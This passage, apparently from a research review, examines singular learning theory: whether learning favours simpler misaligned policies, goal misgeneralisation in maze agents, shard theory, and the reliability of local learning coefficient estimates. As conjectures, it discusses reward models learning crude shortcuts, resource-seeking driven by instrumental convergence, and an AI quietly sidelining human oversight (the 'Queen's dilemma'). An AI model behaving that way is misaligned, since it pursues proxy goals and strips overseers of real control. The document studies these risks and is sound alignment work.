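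The last row describes training data that do not distinguish between two goals, as when the cheese is always in the corner. The simple policy is then favoured at every sample size, by odds of roughly n^δλ to 1, so more data of the same kind strengthen the preference for it. If some episodes separate the goals, the corner-seeking policy loses return only in those episodes, so δG is proportional to their share of the data, and even a small share makes n\* finite. This would fit the CoinRun result of Langosco and colleagues, in which placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation, although they did not measure λ.

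The value of n\* is only a rough guide. Elliott and colleagues derive it by dropping the smaller terms of the free energy, and say that only experiments can settle whether this is reasonable. A different prior can delay or remove a transition. In reinforcement learning, n\* also depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward doubles δG but leaves λ unchanged, so n\* in the example falls from 43,000 episodes to about 20,000.

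The theorem behind the formula also requires that no possible episode earn more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. A policy that is only locally optimal must meet a further condition, which limits how much the regret estimates can vary between it and nearby weights. Elliott and colleagues prove that globally optimal policies always meet this condition. A misaligned policy with excess regret isn't globally optimal, so someone has to check the condition before applying the theorem to it.

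### Simpler policies that are misaligned

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues define alignment as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants. They imagine developers who supply a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, so complete that only the aligned behaviour achieves the lowest possible loss. Even then, they argue, a learner with limited data might learn a shortcut that follows most of the specification and uses fewer effective parameters. Compressing the model afterwards, by deleting weights or storing them less precisely, could make this worse because it also gives up accuracy for simplicity.

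Elliott and colleagues apply the same reasoning to guarantees of safety. Such guarantees usually assume that training comes close enough to an optimal policy, which is safe. Let δG be the largest acceptable shortfall from that policy, and call any policy with a larger shortfall misaligned. A misaligned policy just beyond the limit can still have the lower free energy if

δλ > δG·n/log n

After a million episodes, a policy with δG = 0.05 would need a coefficient lower by more than about 3,600. The required difference grows almost in proportion to the amount of data, so further training helps to rule such policies out. Elliott and colleagues suggest that an agent that falls short may be running a different algorithm from the optimal agent, one that learning favours at that stage because it is simpler. People tend to regard such an agent as an unfinished version of the optimal one.

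Elliott and colleagues' definition covers only misalignment that reduces the training return. An agent that learned to seek the corner while the cheese was always there would not count as misaligned, since its training return could be perfect. They nevertheless describe goal misgeneralisation as arguably an example of the same phenomenon, and the formula applies to it with δG set to zero. More training can correct the policy when δG is positive, but not when it is zero.

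The argument also assumes that the aligned solution has the higher coefficient, which is a conjecture. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues support it by pointing out that human values involve many contingent rules, edge cases and fine moral distinctions, which a network would need extra structure to represent. They don't report measurements of λ for aligned and misaligned versions of the same system. If the aligned version were simpler, the formula would favour it.

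The argument also assumes that gradient descent selects solutions as Bayesian learning does, which Levine counts as a central open question. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one encouraging case from Carroll and colleagues, who trained transformers to do linear regression on examples in the prompt. The networks first approached a solution that worked for new regression problems, then moved to one that had memorised the training problems and had a higher LLC estimate. The formula leads one to expect this order, but here the simpler solution generalised, so a bias towards low λ can also be helpful.

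### Reward models and resource-seeking

Elliott and colleagues suggest two further applications, both conjectural. One concerns the *reward models* used in RLHF. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Other researchers have found that reward models can learn crude rules such as "longer responses are better" or "lists are better". Elliott and colleagues propose that reward models learn these rules because the rules are simpler than a real understanding of quality. The main model would then amplify the error by producing longer responses.

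This requires the crude rule to fit the preference data about as well as the alternative, or to be much simpler. Suppose a length rule predicts 60% of people's choices and a fuller model of quality predicts 75%. If the length rule is 60% confident in every prediction and the fuller model is 75% confident, their losses are 0.673 and 0.562 per comparison. With 100,000 comparisons, the length rule has the lower free energy only if its coefficient is lower by more than about 960. Large networks have enough weights to make a difference of that size possible, but Elliott and colleagues cite no estimates of the coefficient for either kind of reward model. The length bias could also have a more ordinary cause, such as people really preferring longer answers.

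The other application concerns *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals would all find it useful to acquire resources and control. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued for it by considering what rational agents would want. Elliott and colleagues add an argument based on complexity. When an agent trains in many environments, the optimal policy recognises each one and acts to suit it. But seeking resources may work fairly well in all of them and may be simpler to represent than many tailored policies. Learning could then favour the resource-seeking policy even though its regret is higher.

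A made-up example shows how the number of environments matters. Suppose there are 1,000 environments, a tailored routine for each adds 5 to λ, and a single resource-seeking policy has a λ of 200. If the routines share no weights, they add 5,000 in total, so δλ is 4,800. With δG = 0.05, the resource-seeking policy remains favored for about 1.4 million episodes, or 1,400 per environment. Real networks reuse structure between tasks, which would lower the total λ of the tailored routines and shrink δλ. How much they reuse is an empirical question. So is whether seeking resources is simple, since an agent needs some understanding of its environment to do it well.

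Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a related example that Murfet calls the Queen's dilemma. An AI system much more capable than people might learn from its data that human decisions are comparatively poor. It could then sideline human input without openly contradicting it, leaving oversight in form only. The example is a conjecture about which patterns future systems will learn, and it doesn't include an estimate of how complex that behaviour would be.

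### What proponents claim for λ

The central claim, as Murfet states it, is that if researchers know two qualitatively different solutions to a problem and can show that one has the lower λ, they have a reason to expect Bayesian learning to prefer it, other things being equal. He is more confident that ordinary training will also prefer it when the solutions are similar, for instance when a network could accommodate a new feature of the data in two ways at some point in training. When the solutions are far apart in weight space, the outcome depends on the whole path of training, which is much harder to relate to the posterior.

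A second claim is that the LLC changes when the solution changes. Elliott and colleagues predict that the LLC rises whenever regret suddenly drops, and test this on the maze agent. Murfet says he trusts changes in the estimates more than their absolute values. A sudden change in the estimate is evidence that a network has reorganised, even when the loss curve looks smooth, but it doesn't show what the new organisation does.

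Because λ depends on the training distribution, proponents also think that developers could use it to steer training. At n = 43,000, raising the coefficient of an unwanted solution by 1 divides its posterior odds by 43,000 if nothing else changes. *Patterning* tests this idea on small transformers that classify bracket sequences and reports that suitably chosen data changed the proportion of networks that learned each of two algorithms.

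In these claims, "simpler" means having a lower λ. Hoogland, in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares λ to the length of a program, but Murfet considers it a mistake to equate the two. A short program is of little use if a small error in running it ruins the result, and a longer program that tolerates errors can have a lower λ. He suggests that this might explain why some language models contain backup components that take over when others fail, and speculates that reinforcement learning might favour agents that make their surroundings safe for their own mistakes. The goal with the shortest description therefore may not have the lowest λ.

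The theory's proven link between λ and generalisation covers only new examples of the same kind as the training data. For a Bayesian learner with n examples, the expected error on such examples exceeds its minimum by about λ/n. With λ = 100 and 10,000 examples, the excess is about 0.01. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* takes this result as support for the common view that flatter solutions generalise better. The result doesn't help distinguish a corner-seeking agent from a cheese-seeking one, because both can do well on new mazes with the cheese in the corner.

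None of these researchers claims that λ identifies the goal. A researcher can't tell from an LLC estimate of 126 that a network has learned to go to the corner, just as file size doesn't show what a file contains. To predict which goal a network will learn, a researcher would first have to identify the candidate solutions by other means, then compare their coefficients and losses. To study what a network's structure does, the same researchers use more detailed measurements, such as susceptibilities, which relate individual components to particular training examples.

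## The case that it says little about goals

Comparing the local learning coefficients of two candidate policies predicts which one a network will learn only if training follows the free energy formula. Sceptics doubt that it does, because the formula describes a Bayesian learner and networks are usually trained by gradient descent. They also doubt that a theory about familiar kinds of data can predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and some question whether a network has a single goal.

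### Gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, whereas ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts a single setting to reduce the loss, one mini-batch at a time. The result depends on the starting point and the path taken, so SGD may be unable to reach a solution even if it holds nearly all the posterior probability. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, sees little reason in advance to expect such methods to prefer singular solutions, though there is growing evidence that they do. Elliott and colleagues describe the theory's relation to the stages of SGD training as conjectural.

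Levine, who calls the question central and open, proposes answering it first for deep linear networks, where exact calculation is possible. When these networks start from small weights, their loss falls in steps separated by long plateaus. Each plateau lies near a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The usual definition of λ fails there because some nearby weights have lower loss than the saddle, so the volume of weights within a given tolerance doesn't shrink to zero as the tolerance does. So even in this simple case, mathematicians would first have to decide which quantity to compare.

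The usual argument for a link between SGD and Bayesian learning relies on noise. Mini-batch gradients differ randomly from the full gradient, and adding the right kind of noise to gradient descent makes it sample from a posterior, as SGLD does. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would do the same if its noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point in weight space. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives a tempered posterior by assuming that the noise varies slowly and that batches are much smaller than the dataset. But *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) notes that real mini-batch noise has more structure than the independent Gaussian noise of Langevin sampling.

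SGD and SGLD can behave very differently. Suppose a network trained on squared error fits every example exactly. Each example's loss is then at its minimum, so every mini-batch gradient is zero and SGD stops. SGLD would keep moving, because its added noise doesn't come from the data. With the loss u²v², SGD would stay at the first point it reached on the cross where the loss is zero, while SGLD would wander along the arms.

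*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant, well-chosen learning rate approximately samples the posterior around an optimum. But Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) object in *Almost Bayesian* that this analysis needs minima shaped like quadratic bowls. Minima of that shape are regular, so λ is always d/2 and carries no information.

Their own model, which allows degenerate minima, treats late training as diffusion through a porous material. λ describes how much room the low-loss weights occupy, and the spectral dimension dₛ describes how much of that room SGD can reach. The distance the weights travel in time t grows like t^(dₛ/2λ). If training settles into a local steady state, the model predicts that the weights follow a tempered version of the posterior, with a temperature that depends on λ.

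Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the power law on three small language models and three image classifiers, and it accounted for about 98% or more of the variation in each. These fits don't test the role of λ, because they estimate only the exponent. dₛ is then calculated as 2λ times that exponent, so any other value of λ would have fitted equally well. The model's prediction that dₛ is at most λ therefore means only that the exponent is at most 1/2, its value for ordinary Brownian motion.

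In a separate experiment, Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared SGD directly with the posterior. They trained many identical networks on a toy dataset of two crescents, approximated the posterior with SGLD, and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After a correction for how accessible the solutions were, the distributions nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009, where zero means identical. Some of this agreement comes from fitting, because they chose the correction's adjustable length scale by comparing the predicted SGD distribution with the observed one. The theory assumes large batches and doesn't fully cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam. It also doesn't predict which of two distant solutions SGD will approach, because its steady state is local.

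Larsson describes how noise could favour low λ in Langevin dynamics with equal noise in all directions, a very small learning rate and starting weights that have zero loss. For example, the loss u⁴v² is zero on both axes. It rises like v² around a typical point on the u-axis, so λ = 1/2 there, and like u⁴ around a typical point on the v-axis, so λ = 1/4 there. Weights that start on the u-axis drift to the origin, pulled more strongly as they approach it, and then stay on the v-axis permanently.

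More generally, Larsson expects the weights to move through regions of ever lower λ until they reach the lowest one connected to the start by a continuous zero-loss path. Larsson identifies the likely limiting motion within each region but doesn't prove that the dynamics converge to it. For a maze agent, the mechanism could turn cheese-seeking into corner-seeking only if such a path connected the two policies.

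The most direct evidence comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020). They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment on two-class problems, using data such as handwritten digits and film reviews, and counted how often SGD produced each pattern of answers on a test set. They then estimated each pattern's posterior probability with a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. These probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, yet correlated closely with SGD's frequencies across several architectures and optimisers. Smaller differences remained, some of which depended on settings such as batch size.

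This supports a roughly Bayesian view of SGD, but it is only indirect evidence about λ, which Mingard and colleagues didn't measure. They also treated functions as the same if their answers matched on ordinary test examples, so two policies that differ only when the cheese moves would count as the same function.

A more modest use of the theory avoids the problem. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of the trained weights as a "local Bayesian model", with the pull towards w\* as its prior. An LLC estimate then measures the trained network, regardless of how training produced it. This justifies using λ to describe a network's structure, but predictions based on the critical sample size still depend on SGD favouring low free energy.

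### Simple functions and low coefficients

Even if SGD were exactly Bayesian, the theory's generalisation result would apply only to new examples from the training distribution. As Levine points out, the theory does not imply that the selected solution implements the intended behaviour rather than a shortcut that matches it on that distribution.

Researchers could still use the free energy formula to predict which of two policies with equal training loss an agent will learn, but only if they know which policy has the lower λ. They might assume that the policy with the simpler goal does.

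Joar Skalse, a co-author of the study by Mingard and colleagues, challenges the assumption behind this in a post on the forum LessWrong, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Skalse accepts that gradient descent is close to Bayesian sampling in practice, but asks why neural networks generalise from limited data when they could express many functions that fit the data and fail on new examples. In Skalse's summary, the theory's apparent answer is that the posterior concentrates on solutions with low λ, these solutions compute simple functions, and simple functions generalise.

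Skalse objects to the second step because λ depends on how weights encode functions, and one can design an encoding in which complicated functions have lower coefficients than simple ones. The theory therefore guarantees good generalisation only relative to biases already built into the model. Skalse calls this guarantee "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because it is useful only if those biases suit the problems the model will face.

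The post illustrates this with a model of 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ perfectly fit the single data point x = 1, y = 1. The constant function is the more natural guess, but Skalse says x⁴ has the lower λ because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged.

The loss on this one data point depends only on the sum of the polynomial's five coefficients, so λ is 1/2 at every solution. If the loss instead compares the whole function with a target, each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ, whether it is a single parameter or a product of several. λ is then 5/2 for both x⁴ and the constant function. They differ in multiplicity, which is at most 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. The volume of weights that nearly compute x⁴ is therefore larger, but only by a power of the logarithm of the tolerance.

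A smaller model illustrates Skalse's point without this problem. If f(x) = a·x⁴ + b³, then λ for the target x⁴ is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, because the loss is very flat in b around b = 0. For the constant target 1, the loss is approximately quadratic in b around b = 1, so λ is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The more complicated function therefore has the lower coefficient. Similarly, "go to the corner" may be easier to describe than "go to the cheese" without having the lower λ, depending on how the network represents corners and cheese.

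Levine gives a related result about goals in a one-dimensional version of the coin game, where a policy learns to imitate optimal play. The rules "move right" and "go to the coin" agree whenever the coin is at the right-hand end. For linear policies, there is a theorem that the input encoding determines which rule the policy learns, and the random starting weights do not. The question is open for networks of finite width, even with only two hidden units.

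Murfet replied to Skalse that λ, unlike program length, measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct setting of the weights within a particular model. He thought the theory was close to explaining how models with excess parameters can generalise at all, but far from explaining why neural networks do so on real data. Skalse agreed that this was exactly the criticism, and later added a note to the post recommending Murfet's explanation.

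Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's claim that the theory ignores the encoding. λ depends on the data distribution, the prior and the map from parameters to predictions, so changing the encoding can change λ. Foré also defended the λ/n result as a real statement about generalisation, though he granted that practitioners seldom train networks in a Bayesian way. But λ's dependence on the encoding doesn't explain why a neural network's encoding should favour functions that people find simple.

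Another commenter suspected that the polynomial example was pathological because its symmetries are the same at every parameter setting, whereas neural networks also have symmetries that exist only at some. For instance, a ReLU network with one input and one output computes a function whose graph is made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide along the line without changing the function. Functions with fewer bends leave more weights free to vary, which is a reason to expect simpler functions to have lower λ.

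Skalse agrees that they probably do in neural networks. The remaining disagreement is about why. Skalse would study directly how weights map to functions, and thinks the theory of λ does little more to explain generalisation once researchers assume that this map favours simple functions. But Skalse expects the theory to help with sudden changes during training.

Skalse also criticises the theory for relying on unlimited data, since classical learning theory already guarantees good generalisation in that limit. In addition, the most singular points may dominate only if the loss is smooth. The loss min(|x|, |y|) is zero on the same cross as u²v² but has kinks. If both variables run from −1 to 1, the central square where both are between −0.1 and 0.1 contains about 10% of the area where this loss is below any given small tolerance. For u²v², that share rises from 18% at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ to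 69% at 10⁻¹², so the crossing slowly comes to dominate. ReLU networks also have kinks in their loss, though Skalse notes that smooth functions can approximate them.

Dmitry Vaintrob raises a related concern in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, which is that the free energy formula holds once there is enough data, but its error at realistic data sizes could be enormous in a network with many parameters. In the discussion of Skalse's post, one defender of the theory called this an empirical question and said that the formula had worked surprisingly well with small datasets in a toy model. Whether it does so for large language models remains open.

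### Networks with more than one drive

An agent might also have no single goal for λ to favour. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (Pope and Turner, 2022) proposes that a person's values consist of many *shards*, learned patterns of thought that past rewards have strengthened and that particular situations activate. For example, when a baby tastes juice, the reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to drinking it. Over time these form a juice shard, which influences behaviour when juice seems available and is otherwise mostly inactive. A person's behaviour depends on which shards are active and how strong they are.

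Pope and Turner base this account on assumptions about the brain, chiefly that much of it starts out roughly random and learns through prediction and reward. If the theory also holds for artificial agents, reward would strengthen whatever computations preceded it, and these need not add up to a single consistent goal.

Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) examined an agent from the study by Langosco and colleagues, a simulated mouse trained to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese appeared at random within the 5 × 5 squares in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse did not reliably go to either the cheese or the corner. It was more likely to go to the cheese if it came near it on the way. They also found eleven channels, or sets of internal signals, that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly redirect the mouse by altering them. The same network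 had learned to seek both the cheese and the corner, and the situation affected which one it went to.

In training, going to the corner region wasn't enough to earn full reward, because the mouse still had to find the cheese there. The agent learned a drive towards the corner anyway. Shard theorists take this as evidence against a common view that training selects the goals that earn the most reward, and that simplicity only decides between goals that earn the same amount.

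The free energy formula doesn't rely on that picture. Below the critical sample size, it can favor a simpler policy even if that policy's return is lower. It also doesn't require a single goal, since λ describes a setting of the weights. A policy of heading for the corner until the cheese is close has a coefficient too. That policy could have lower regret than pure corner-seeking and a lower λ than pure cheese-seeking, in which case the formula might explain why the agent learned it. Turner, Mini and colleagues did not estimate λ, so their results don't test this explanation.

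Even so, we can't tell from a single λ for the whole network how much each drive contributes to it. If separate sets of weights implement the two drives, and the excess loss is the sum of one term from each set, then the coefficients add. A total of 126 could then be 63 plus 63 or 120 plus 6. Even if we knew both coefficients, we couldn't tell which drive is stronger, because a drive that needs few weights can still control most of the agent's decisions. In a real network the drives probably share weights, which makes the total even harder to divide between them.

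### Analogy, observation and proof

Shard theory began as an analogy with brains. The analogy is a good reason to look for several drives in a trained agent, but it can't establish that a particular network has them, since brains and artificial networks differ in structure and in how they learn. The analogy also doesn't give a formula for how strong each drive will be. The maze study is firmer evidence because the researchers changed the agent's behaviour by intervening on its internal signals. But it concerns one small network in one game, and larger systems might combine their drives into something more unified.

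Singular learning theory starts from proofs, which can establish precise conditional statements such as the free energy formula. Researchers still have to observe a real network to find out whether it meets the conditions and which goal corresponds to which coefficient.

Training the maze agent for longer might distinguish between the two accounts. If its corner drive slightly reduces its return on the training mazes, the free energy formula predicts that a better policy will replace the current one after enough episodes. Shard theory makes it more plausible that the drive would persist, because an agent's existing drives affect which situations it enters and therefore which behaviour reward strengthens. During the extra training, researchers could record the agent's regret, its LLC estimates and where it goes when the cheese is far from the corner.

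## How far the estimates can be trusted

Recording LLC estimates during extra training would help only if the estimates follow λ closely enough. Researchers can check this directly only where they know λ, which they don't for most trained networks. They therefore test samplers on simplified networks with known coefficients and rely on indirect checks for other networks.

### Tests on deep linear networks

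A deep linear network computes a single matrix, the product of its weight matrices. With one layer the model is regular, but with two or more it is singular, because many different sets of weight matrices give the same product. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest λ among a deep linear network's optimal solutions, and results by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi from the same year give λ at the other optimal ones.

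Suppose a network with two 5 × 5 weight matrices has to learn a 5 × 5 target matrix of rank 1. It has 50 weights, so λ would be 25 in a regular model. Aoyagi's formula gives 10.5, which is the value when both weight matrices have rank 1. If the first matrix has rank 5 and the second has rank 1, λ is 12.5. The two solutions behave identically on every input, so a difference in λ between two agents doesn't by itself show that they have different goals.

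Furman and Lau estimated λ for 545 randomly generated deep linear networks with between about 1,000 and 100 million weights. They used each network to generate its own training data, so that its weights were exactly at a minimum, and then ran SGLD. The estimates were close to Aoyagi's values over the whole range of sizes, and remained accurate when the weights came from a training run. About 100 runs finished at each of the smaller sizes but only 54 at 100 million weights, because some chains diverged and computing resources were limited.

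These tests compared each estimate with the lowest λ of the network, which isn't always the λ of the weights tested. In the 5 × 5 example, a perfect estimate of 12.5 would look 19% too high.

Hitchcock and Hoogland avoided this problem by constructing weights whose own λ they could calculate. They began with simple matrices of zeros and ones with chosen ranks, then changed the basis between layers at random, which alters the weights but not λ. They built two kinds of solution. "Special" solutions have the lowest λ the network allows, and the researchers tested these in networks with up to about 100 million weights. "Generic" solutions are arbitrary, and calculating their λ requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limited these networks to about 10,000 weights.

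The tests compared plain SGLD, its RMSProp and Adam-like versions, and two samplers that give the weights momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT. They covered 100 learning problems with a million data points each, using a single chain of 50,000 steps with the first 90% discarded. For the special solutions, every sampler had some step size at which its average relative error was about zero. For plain SGLD, however, a significant fraction of the runs at those step sizes failed numerically, so the average describes only the runs that didn't fail. The RMSProp and Adam-like versions had a better combination of low average error and low spread. Their advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million weights, narrower at 100 million, and less clear at 100,000.

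Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured how often a pair of estimates came out in the same order as the two true coefficients. A sampler that always returned half the true coefficient would score 100%, and one that returned random numbers would score about 50%. The RMSProp and Adam-like versions again did best in the larger networks. Both ordered the coefficients reliably at smaller step sizes than they needed to estimate the values reliably. This would happen if short steps left the burn-in unfinished and lowered all the estimates together, and it supports Murfet's view that changes in the estimates are more trustworthy than absolute values. But the test was fairly easy, because many pairs had very different coefficients. Widths in the 10-million class ranged from 500 to 2,000, whereas the coefficients of two agents with the same architecture might differ by only a few per cent.

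Plain SGLD estimated λ accurately at generic solutions but underestimated it at special solutions in networks of the same size. The RMSProp and Adam-like versions systematically overestimated λ at generic solutions, though their estimates varied less, and the researchers have no explanation for the overestimation. The two samplers with momentum did best across both kinds of solution. Nobody has tested generic solutions in large networks, so the recommendation of RMSProp rests on tests at the most degenerate solutions, and training may not end at those. Both biases would also tend to exaggerate differences in degeneracy, such as the one between 10.5 and 12.5 in the example.

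No theorem guarantees these results. Convergence proofs for SGLD assume that the gradient doesn't grow too quickly with distance. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows too quickly whenever N is greater than 1. For a single weight w with loss w⁴, at nβ = 30 and a step size of 0.001, the gradient step multiplies w by 1 − 0.06w². Once |w| is above about 5.8, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before, so the chain diverges. A chain that starts at the minimum would practically never get that far, because the loss at that distance is above 1,100. It could therefore give good local estimates for a very long time, even without a long-run guarantee. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the success of local sampling in real networks as an open theoretical problem.

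### Known values beyond linear networks

Deep linear networks also lack some of the degeneracy that other models can have. Their λ is always half the *codimension* of the zero-loss set (the number of weights minus the set's dimension), but in general this value is only an upper bound on λ. For the loss w⁴, the zero-loss set is a single point, so the bound is 1/2, but λ is 1/4. A sampler could therefore pass every test on linear networks and still give wrong estimates for a network whose loss is flatter than quadratic in some directions.

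Graziani's 2026 result on polynomial neural networks gives exact values of λ for models with a nonlinearity. Researchers could construct weights at the points it covers and use them as further test cases, but λ at those points is again half of a dimension count, so these cases wouldn't test the flatter kinds of degeneracy. The result also doesn't cover attention, normalisation layers or the weights at which training stops.

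The codimension bound applies to any network for which part of the zero-loss set is known. For example, a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of twenty units and ten outputs has 850 weights and biases, so λ is at most half that, 425. Each of the 40 hidden units normally has one direction of rescaling that leaves the function unchanged, which lowers the bound to 405. An estimate of 600 would have to be wrong, but an estimate of 300 is within the bound and could still be badly wrong.

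Researchers can also check whether estimates respect known properties of λ. Furman and Lau rescaled two adjacent layers of small ReLU networks by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, without changing the function each network computed. The estimates stayed the same within statistical error, as they should, because this rescaling doesn't change λ. However, Furman and Lau set each layer's step size by hand to compensate for the rescaling, and in practice a sampler has to adapt its step sizes as it runs. The check can reveal that an estimator is inconsistent, but it can't rule out bias, since an estimator that always returned half of λ would also pass.

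### Choosing settings without a known answer

For an ordinary network, researchers judge the sampler mainly by its *loss trace*, a plot of the loss against the number of steps. In a good trace, the loss rises from its trained value and then fluctuates around a stable level. Furman and Lau warn that a long, slow upward slope can mean the estimate is much too low. They also recommend calculating, for a fraction of the steps, the probability that an exact sampler would have accepted the step. They aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95, since lower values indicate numerical error. Larger networks usually need smaller steps and therefore longer chains, so researchers have to retune the sampler for each size.

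For the linear-regression transformers described earlier, Carroll and colleagues followed the common procedure of sweeping over step sizes and values of nβ to look for a plateau, where the estimates change little, or for the "elbow" at its edge. They then used nβ = 30 and ran 8 chains of 4,000 steps, discarding the first 2,500 steps of each, which left 12,000 draws for each estimate.

Identifying a plateau takes judgement, and there may not be one. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, swept the step size for the cross u²v² at nβ = 10,000. The true λ is 1/2, but numerical integration gives 0.43 as the correct value of the mean-loss estimate at these settings. The table lists averages over five runs, with the step size expressed as h·nβ/2, the factor that multiplies the gradient.

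| Scaled step size | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.31 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

The first value is probably so high because the chains started slightly off the cross and barely moved. From the second row on, the estimates rise steadily through the correct value without levelling off. Cai chose 0.05 because the runs at that setting agreed best, and got 0.40. Someone choosing by eye between 0.01 and 0.1 could have reported anything from 0.35 to 0.45. These runs even had advantages that runs on a real network lack, since the sampler used exact gradients and the calculation used the exact minimum loss.

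*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* describes a more elaborate search over step size, nβ and γ at several training checkpoints. The researchers rejected settings whose loss traces had large spikes, failed to level off or were strongly correlated from step to step. They also rejected settings where separate chains levelled off at different loss values. If no setting passed, they tried more values, lengthened the chains or enlarged the batches until one setting worked at every selected checkpoint. The search ended at nβ = 50 for one network and 1,385 for another.

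These criteria don't depend on the quantity being measured, which makes it harder to pick settings that happen to give the expected result. But several settings may pass, and the criteria don't identify the most accurate one. The researchers didn't systematically study how much their results depend on the settings, and they leave how best to tune them to future work. They argue that their measurements are sound because they could use them to predict independent results. For example, they used the measurements to predict which training data would help one network learn faster, and retraining confirmed the prediction. This is good evidence that the sampler detected a real property of the network, but it doesn't show that the estimated values are accurate.

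### Checkpoints that are not minima

Researchers often estimate λ repeatedly during training, at checkpoints where the loss is still falling. The usual definition of λ doesn't apply at such points, but the estimator still returns a number. Cai calculates it for a loss that is purely linear. Let x = w − w\* be the displacement from the checkpoint and g the gradient there, so that the loss changes by g·x. The sampler's density is then proportional to

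exp(−nβ·g·x − (γ/2)·‖x‖²)

This is a normal distribution with mean −nβ·g/γ and variance 1/γ in every direction. The average change in loss is g times that mean, or −nβ·‖g‖²/γ. Multiplying by nβ gives

λ̂ = −(nβ)²·‖g‖²/γ

In Cai's notation this is −t²h²‖g‖², where t is nβ and h is the localisation radius 1/√γ (not the step size). With nβ = 30, γ = 1 and a gradient of length 0.1, the estimate is −9. If γ is ten times smaller, the estimate is −90. A linear loss has no minimum and no curvature, so these numbers measure only how far the chain moved down the slope before the pull towards w\* stopped it.

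In a real network, the loss usually slopes down from the checkpoint to a lower point nearby. If the chain settles around a minimum there, the estimate is too low by about nβ times the difference in loss between the checkpoint and that minimum. A difference of 0.01 lowers the estimate by 0.3 at nβ = 30, but by 720 at nβ = 72,000. The high inverse temperatures that bring λ̂ closer to the definition of λ also make it far more sensitive to unfinished training.

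Cai observed this in five small networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, sampled at nβ = 10,000. After one pass through the training data, or *epoch*, the mean-loss estimate averaged −3,161. The sampled loss was therefore about 0.32 below the checkpoint's training loss of 0.79, so the sampler had in effect continued the training. The average estimate stayed negative through epoch 8.

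A negative estimate at least reveals the problem. The slope may also have lowered a positive estimate by an unknown amount, and the estimate can then rise during training simply because the slope flattens. Changing the reference loss doesn't reliably solve this. Cai recalculated the estimates from the same samples, using as the reference either the lowest loss on each sampler's path or the lowest loss on the path from the final checkpoint.

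| Epoch | Reference: checkpoint | Reference: lowest on path | Reference: lowest on final path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 503 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 91 |

Between epochs 40 and 100, the estimate rises with the first reference and falls with the other two. Depending on the reference, a researcher could conclude from the same samples that the networks were becoming more complex or less complex.

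Furman and Lau used a different remedy to follow deep linear networks during training. At each checkpoint, they replaced the correct outputs in the data with the network's own outputs, which made the checkpoint a minimum with zero loss. The estimates rose when the training loss dropped and the network began to compute a matrix of higher rank. These estimates describe how precisely the weights must be set to reproduce the network's current behaviour, which differs from λ for the original task.

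The variance estimator needs no reference loss, but a slope affects it too. For the linear loss it gives +(nβ)²·‖g‖²/γ, which is the mean-loss estimate with the opposite sign, so running both estimators is a useful check. If the mean-loss estimate is low or negative while the variance estimate is high, the checkpoint probably isn't at a minimum.

### Noise from mini-batches

The variance estimator also picks up the differences between mini-batches. If each recorded loss is an average over N batches and a single batch has noise of variance σ², then

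observed variance = variance of the true loss + σ²/N

and the estimator multiplies both terms by (nβ)². Cai tested this on the loss w², where λ is 1/2, with nβ = 10,000, σ = 0.002 and N = 64. The noise adds 10,000² × 0.002²/64 = 6.25, and the uncorrected estimate was indeed 6.83.

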